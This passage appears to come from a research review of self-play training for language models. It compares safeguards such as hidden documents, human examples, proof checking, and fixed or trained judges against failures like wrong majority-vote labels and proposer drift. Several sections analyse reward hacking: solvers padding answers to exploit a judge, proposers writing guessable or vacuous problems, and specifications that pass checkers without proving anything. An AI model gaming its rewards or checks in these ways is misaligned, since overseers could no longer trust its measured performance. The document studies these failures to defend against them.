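Every pair of models from different families overlapped less than any pair from the same family. After training, models from the same family still agreed more often, with matching majority answers on 79.8 percent of problems, compared with 68.4 percent for models from different families. Giving one of the models reworded questions lowered agreement to 60.4 percent.

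Four models from different families, trained on their peers' votes with reworded questions, averaged 49.8 percent over seven tests, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained on their own votes. They scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than the same models trained on the true answers. Peer votes are unlikely to be better labels than the true answers, so chance may account for some of these small differences.

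The larger benefit was stability. Models that learned from their own votes collapsed late in training, and by the end, models that learned from each other's votes scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues also trained each model in a pair on its own votes and pooled the two models' answers. The pairs that had exchanged votes still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher, so extra computation does not explain the result.

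Two models can still come to agree on something false. *Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning* (2026) trains two models partly on how consistent their outputs are with each other. To discourage agreement on wrong outputs, it rewards one of them much more for its own grounded performance than for consistency. Co-RL has no such reward and relies on the models staying different. If they came to agree on everything, each would in effect be training on its own votes again.

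### Copying can undo the variety

Members of a population also become more alike when they copy from one another. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied this in groups of five language-model agents whose weights never changed. Each agent kept a library of written instructions for following users' requests, and in each round it could revise its instructions, copy another agent's, or do neither.

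Copying gave no clear advantage once Jha and colleagues counted every token the groups had used. At equal token counts, groups that could copy scored 0.14 percentage points higher than groups that could not with the model GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant. But copying did reduce the number of independent ideas. With GPT-OSS, the five agents' final instructions traced back to an average of one first revision in groups that could copy and 4.83 in groups that could not. With GLM, the averages were 2.33 and 5.

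A simpler experiment suggests why. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs and could look at one another's choices. With a smaller GPT-OSS model, the option an agent copied was better than anything it had found itself in 93 percent of comparable cases. Each agent gained by copying, but the group tried far fewer options. Requiring agents to try something new in 15 percent of rounds widened the search but did not give the copying groups a reliable advantage. In the experiments with written instructions, GLM agents that copied four times spread over the run finished 2.4 points above agents that did all their copying early, probably because their peers had had time to find something worth copying.

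PopuLoRA's replacement step is also a form of copying, and it changes weights directly. Because it replaces one member in four every ten steps, all the solvers could soon descend from one or two ancestors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report ancestry, but the members' nearly identical LiveCodeBench scores would be consistent with shared ancestry. Counting lineages, as Jha and colleagues did, would show whether the eight members were still different learners.

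### Which failures a population reaches

The evidence that population training helps is strongest for cycling and for dependence on one partner. A learner that keeps playing stored opponents starts losing if it forgets how to beat them, and one that trains with many partners gains less from adapting to any one partner's habits. This protection comes from the range of opponents, so training several models at once does not provide it if they are all alike or if the system discards past versions. Training against exploiters also removes weaknesses that ordinary opponents would miss, but only those the exploiters find.

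Giving the proposer and solver separate weights seems to be enough to fix a proposer's drift towards trivial problems. Adding more models to the population does not help against problems that depend on luck. A proposer that asks solvers to guess a random number from 1 to 4 earns the same reward from every solver, so pairing it with different solvers gives it no reason to stop.

Training a population also does not fix a weak verifier. All of PopuLoRA's members rely on the same Python check and the same data gate. If that gate admitted programs with ambiguous outputs, every solver would receive the same unreliable rewards, and the replacement step would favour whichever members exploited them best. Several debaters facing one judge have the same problem, since a trick that fools the judge works for all of them and can spread through copying.

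Voting cannot correct errors that all the members share. Suppose five models are each wrong on 30 percent of problems. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 16 percent, and adding members brings that figure close to zero. Now suppose every model gives the same wrong answer on 20 percent of the problems, and the remaining errors are independent. Each model is still wrong on 30 percent, but the majority of five is wrong on about 21 percent, and adding members cannot bring that figure below 20. Models from different families share fewer errors, but developers train many of them on similar text. On more than a quarter of Yang and colleagues' problems, neither Qwen nor Llama had the right answer.

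## Which other safeguards work, and against which failures?

If no model in a population knows the right answer, voting among them cannot produce it. Several research groups have therefore added outside material, such as documents or problems written by people, or a checker that accepts only proofs. Others have worked on the judge for tasks with no single right answer, or left the proposer untrained so that it cannot drift.

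### Documents the solver cannot see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, with a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage and is rewarded only for matching that answer, so agreement among its own answers is not rewarded. Each new passage also gives the proposer something different to ask about.

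The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, s, and peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

reward = e^(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

With eight attempts, four successes earn 1, two earn 0.82 and one earns 0.37. An invalid question costs 0.1.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Much later, it described a planet whose moon is the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked how far away the star was. The answer, 149.6 million kilometres, was the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun. The proposer had written a multi-step question whose answer it could copy from the passage. But it relied on its own geometry to connect the question to that answer, and if the geometry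 had been wrong, the solver would have been rewarded for a wrong answer.

| Average on 11 tests | Qwen, 4 billion weights | Qwen, 8 billion | OctoThinker, 3 billion | OctoThinker, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed proposer with 32 billion weights | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
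| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

In a separate comparison on the smaller Qwen model, the system scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The choice of documents also affected what the solver learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning.

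Liu, Jin and colleagues also ran a form of the cross-play test that Kenton and colleagues used on debaters. Later proposers lowered the step-200 solver's solve rate from 55 to 35 percent, while later solvers raised the solve rate on the step-200 proposer's questions from 55 to 85 percent. The increase is good evidence that the solver improved without forgetting. The decrease is harder to interpret, because a proposer that mislabelled more of its questions would also lower the solve rate.

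Mislabelled questions may also explain conflicting results about the proposer's reward. When Chae and colleagues put R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero, accuracy fell slightly, but in SPICE, R-Zero's formula scored 43.6 and Absolute Zero's 40.7. A question with a wrong label usually has a low solve rate, and Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward for low solve rates above zero. This does little harm when Python supplies the answers, but a proposer that takes answers from a document can misread it.

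Hiding the passage also means the proposer can be rewarded for questions the solver can only guess at. The proposer can write questions with four options, so if it asks for an obscure figure that the solver cannot know or work out, the solver will guess right a quarter of the time. Averaged over the possible results of eight attempts, such a question gives the proposer a reward of 0.68, compared with 0.91 for one the solver gets right half the time. The proposer is told to write questions that are solvable without the passage, but the reward does not enforce this.

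### A few human examples

Yu and colleagues kept R-Zero's majority-vote labels and added problems written by people. In their system, R-Few, the proposer's prompt contains zero to five of these problems, drawn at random from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 (1 or 5 percent of a dataset of 232,000). The solver also trains on problems from the pool, with extra weight.

| Average on nine tests | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
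|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent of the dataset | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, published scores | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary training on the whole dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The examples kept the proposer's problems from narrowing. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and recovered only as the problems became very long. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady over 100 steps of solver training. Examples from one subject also tended to improve the solver most in that subject, so developers can use examples to steer training.

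It is less clear how much of the accuracy gain comes from better proposed problems, because R-Few's solver also practises on thousands of human problems that R-Zero's solver never sees. A run that trained only on those problems would show how much they contribute by themselves. Training the proposer did help, since without it the larger model's average in mathematics fell from 71.0 to 68.0. R-Few also does not address false agreement. Human examples show the proposer what a sound problem looks like, but the solver's votes still decide the answer to each new problem.

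### Proofs that programs are correct

In code, a proof can replace the vote. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a proposer writes specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Each specification states which inputs a program must handle (preconditions) and what its output must satisfy (postconditions). The solver writes a program and a proof, and if Verus accepts them, the program meets the specification on every permitted input. Ordinary tests check only some inputs, so a program that answers "yes" only for the number 3 would pass a test of whether it recognises 3 as prime.

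Verus sometimes rejects correct programs because it cannot complete the proof. To avoid penalising the solver for these rejections, Wilf and colleagues trained it only on accepted solutions. They did not update the proposer's weights. They prompted it with 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the current solve rate, and asked it for a new one at a given level.

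The solver, a model with three billion parameters, started from the specifications in one dataset, Dafny2Verus. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on the first attempt.

| Test | No new specifications | New specifications, proofs checked | New specifications, proofs not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 34.5 | 65.6 | 31.8 |
| MBPP | 11.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| HumanEval | 11.0 | 16.2 | 7.8 |

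Without the proof check, the new specifications brought almost no benefit, and on two of the three tests the solver did worse than it did without them. Changes to the proposer's prompt mattered less. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average over all measures by 5.6 percent. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver passed 55 percent of its attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 percent at those meant to be hard. Keeping the same examples in every prompt lowered the average by 10.6 percent, because the proposer repeated itself more. Even with changing examples, only 45.3 percent of its specifications were unique.

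A proof guarantees that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself may be flawed. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition should require that no number in the list exceeds the result and that the result is in the list. If the proposer leaves out the second requirement, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can represent will pass. If a precondition requires a list with more than five items and fewer than three, every program meets the specification because no such list exists.

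Wilf and colleagues check specifications before using them, but the check replaces the program with a stub that Verus accepts without proof. This catches specifications that Verus cannot read, but both of the bad ones above would pass. Their proposer could not gain reward by writing such specifications. A proposer rewarded based on the solve rate would also gain little from trivial ones, but it might drift toward convoluted ones, as the theorem-proving proposer did under an equally strict checker.

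*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass a proof checker without being proved correct. Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, another language with a proof checker. On one set of coding problems, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition, so there was no general claim about their output to prove. The method's prompt had not included any postconditions, so the model was not gaming the checker. Their own method requires each program to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but on two benchmarks, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

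These experiments did not involve self-play, but models that write their own specifications face the same difficulty. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification can be good enough to verify one program and still allow wrong ones. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that specification quality remains a bottleneck.

### A fixed judge for open-ended tasks

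Summaries, plans and long explanations have no single answer to prove or look up. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the original model to judge them. The proposer reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it. The judge reads the same document and writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good response. The solver does not see the document or the rubric and has to search for the information it needs. The solver's score is the share of criteria its response meets, and the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half.

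Two further rules guard against exploits. The judge applies quality gates, which check that each task is based on the document and names people, places or things clearly enough for the solver to find them. A length penalty lowers the solver's score for very long answers, because the judge tends to prefer them. Kwan and colleagues removed each protection in turn and also tried freezing the proposer after the first round.

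| Version, model with 8 billion weights | Average on eight open-ended tests after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Proposer frozen after round 1 | 40.5 |
| No quality gates | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the gates, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks that ignored the document. Its reward favours tasks on which the solver meets about half the criteria, and a solver can do that on a generic task with a generic answer. Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and cut its reasoning short to make room for them. Both versions kept pace with the full system through the second round and fell behind only in the third, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would have missed both failures.

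With its safeguards, the system did about as well as ordinary training on roughly 9,000 prompts chosen by people. It scored higher on two of three models (34.8 against 33.4, and 43.1 against 41.5) and slightly lower on the third (38.5 against 39.0).

The judge's main weakness was writing rubrics. Varying the grading model's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average score by only 0.7 points, but using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model often left out facts from the document, so almost any response on the right topic could meet its criteria. As with weak specifications, reliable grading is of little use if the criteria are too lax.

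### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may also stop being useful once the solver writes answers that the judge can no longer tell apart. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to prevent this by training the judge together with the proposer and solver. Their judge is a reward model, which reads a task and a response and returns a number. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is supposed to be better, with training that raises

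P(better response wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of better − score of worse)))

The way each pair is built, not the judge's own scores, decides which response counts as better. In half the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

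Chu and colleagues compared training the judge with keeping it frozen, in a system whose players had four billion weights. Training the judge raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 16.4 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, and then the frozen-judge version levelled off. The full system improved through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked in the second.

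These labels were often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge which response in each pair was better. In the first round, it rated the combined answer better only 21.1 percent of the time, probably because the solver could not yet handle the parts reliably. It rated the solver's answer better than the proposer's 87.9 percent of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55 percent of the labels were right, barely better than chance. By the later rounds, the combined answers were judged better 70 to 80 percent of the time and the solver's answers about 66 percent.

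The judge's limits may not fully explain why the frozen-judge version levelled off. A smaller, three-billion-parameter judge should reach its limit sooner, yet it led to higher scores on open-ended tests than the larger judge, both when frozen (19.6 against 16.4) and when trained (22.3 against 20.8). The full system also helped much less with a Llama model as proposer and solver, raising the open-ended average only from 17.0 to 17.3.

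### Can the players game a judge that learns?

*J-Zero* avoids the loop in majority voting where one wrong verdict makes the next more likely, because the judge never labels its own training pairs. But the players write all the responses in those pairs, so they can still influence what the judge learns. Suppose confident filler raises the solver's score, so the solver learns to add it. The proposer's answers may not contain filler, and because the solver's answers always count as better, the judge learns to score filler even higher.

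The combined answers could correct this. In those pairs, the solver's single attempt counts as worse, so if the proposer leaves out the filler when it combines the parts, the judge learns to penalize filler. The proposer is instructed to avoid unnecessary length. Whether the judge becomes easier or harder to exploit depends on which kind of pair influences it more.

Some evidence suggests that the judge became harder to exploit. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, rose from 92.6 to 94.0 percent over the ten rounds. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better response has the plainer style, where accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 percent. A judge that had learned to reward polish would have done worse on those pairs. However, the responses in RM-Bench come from models that never trained against this judge, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge responses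 from a model that had. A stricter test would be to freeze the final judge, train a new solver against it for a long time, and have people check whether the quality of the solver's responses rises with the judge's score.

*J-Zero* also relies more on outside models than its name suggests. Its judge started as an existing reward model, and other language models graded the open-ended tests. If those models share the judge's preferences, part of the measured improvement could come from matching those preferences more closely.

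### Leaving the proposer untrained

Most of these systems also train the proposer, which is where several of the earlier failures began. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, left its weights alone and adapted the choice of problems instead. A frozen model writes 2,000 problems and then suggests a changed version of each. The solver answers both versions several times, and each gets a score like R-Zero's difficulty reward, with a penalty for repetition. The changed version replaces the original with probability

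min(1, e^((new score − old score) ÷ β))

The search always accepts a change that raises the score. With β = 0.2, it accepts a drop from 0.89 to 0.67 a third of the time, which keeps it from getting stuck. After up to five suggested changes per problem, the solver trains on the surviving problems, using its own majority votes as labels. The next round starts with new problems.

The rule comes from a known result about trained proposers. If a proposer maximises its score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model, its best strategy is to write each problem with a probability proportional to

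original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Deng and colleagues try to sample from this distribution directly. Their rule is approximate because the exact version would also need the probability that the model writes each problem and each change.

| Average on seven mathematics tests after three rounds | OctoThinker, 3 billion weights | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 25.9 | 45.9 | 52.9 |
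| Frozen proposer, no changes to problems | 27.5 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Frozen proposer, with changes | 28.3 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

Training took 52 to 61 percent less time than with R-Zero. Because the proposer is never trained, it can be a commercial model whose weights are secret. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as proposer, the four-billion-parameter solver's average rose from 47.6 to 49.6, but nearly all of that gain came from four more correct answers on one 30-problem test.

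A frozen proposer cannot learn to write "or" chains or other worthless problems, but ambiguous problems and guessing games still score well, so the selection rule can let them accumulate within a round. Starting each round afresh keeps these problems from carrying over but also discards whatever the last round found. Deng and colleagues acknowledge both the risk from ambiguous problems and the lack of memory between rounds. They ran only three rounds, too few to show whether the method avoids R-Zero's later decline.

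The method also can't change the mix of problems as much as a trained proposer can. If scores run from 0 to 1, the formula can make a problem at most e^(1/β) times as likely as before, or about 148 times with β = 0.2. A type of problem that the model originally writes once in a million attempts would still appear less than once in 6,000 attempts. The same limit applies to a trained proposer with the same penalty, but developers often make the penalty so small that the limit hardly matters.

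Other experiments suggest that freezing the proposer reduces the solver's gains. In *SCOPE*, the solver gained only 0.8 points after the proposer stopped learning, compared with 3.4 when the proposer continued, because the tasks became too easy. Selecting harder versions of problems should reduce this loss, but no experiment has compared this approach with continued proposer training over many rounds.

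The solver's side has a limit too. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method makes the solver more consistent, even on the problems where its answers disagree most. Under the proof's conditions, training moves the solver too little to change its original majority answers, so the proof cannot guarantee an error rate below the share of those answers that were wrong.

### Safeguards and failures

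In the table, "tested" means researchers compared training with and without the safeguard and measured the failure or its effect on accuracy. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect the safeguard to help but no such comparison, and "unknown" means there is neither. The one failed test was in theorem proving, where strict proof checking did not stop the proposer from drifting. None of these projects measured how many problems depended on luck, so the table leaves that failure out.

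| Safeguard | Wrong labels or grades | Repetition | Drift to useless problems | Exploiting a judge or checker | Stalled or falling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents hidden from the solver | Argued | Argued | Argued | Unknown | Tested, helped |
| Human examples | Unknown | Tested, helped | Argued | Unknown | Tested, helped |
| Proof checking | Tested, helped | Unknown | Tested, failed | Argued | Tested, helped |
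| Fixed judge with gates and length penalty | Unknown | Argued | Tested, helped | Tested, helped | Tested, helped for three rounds |
| Trained judge | Tested, helped slightly | Unknown | Unknown | Argued | Tested, helped for ten rounds |
| Untrained proposer with selection | Unknown | Unknown | Argued | Unknown | Unknown beyond three rounds |
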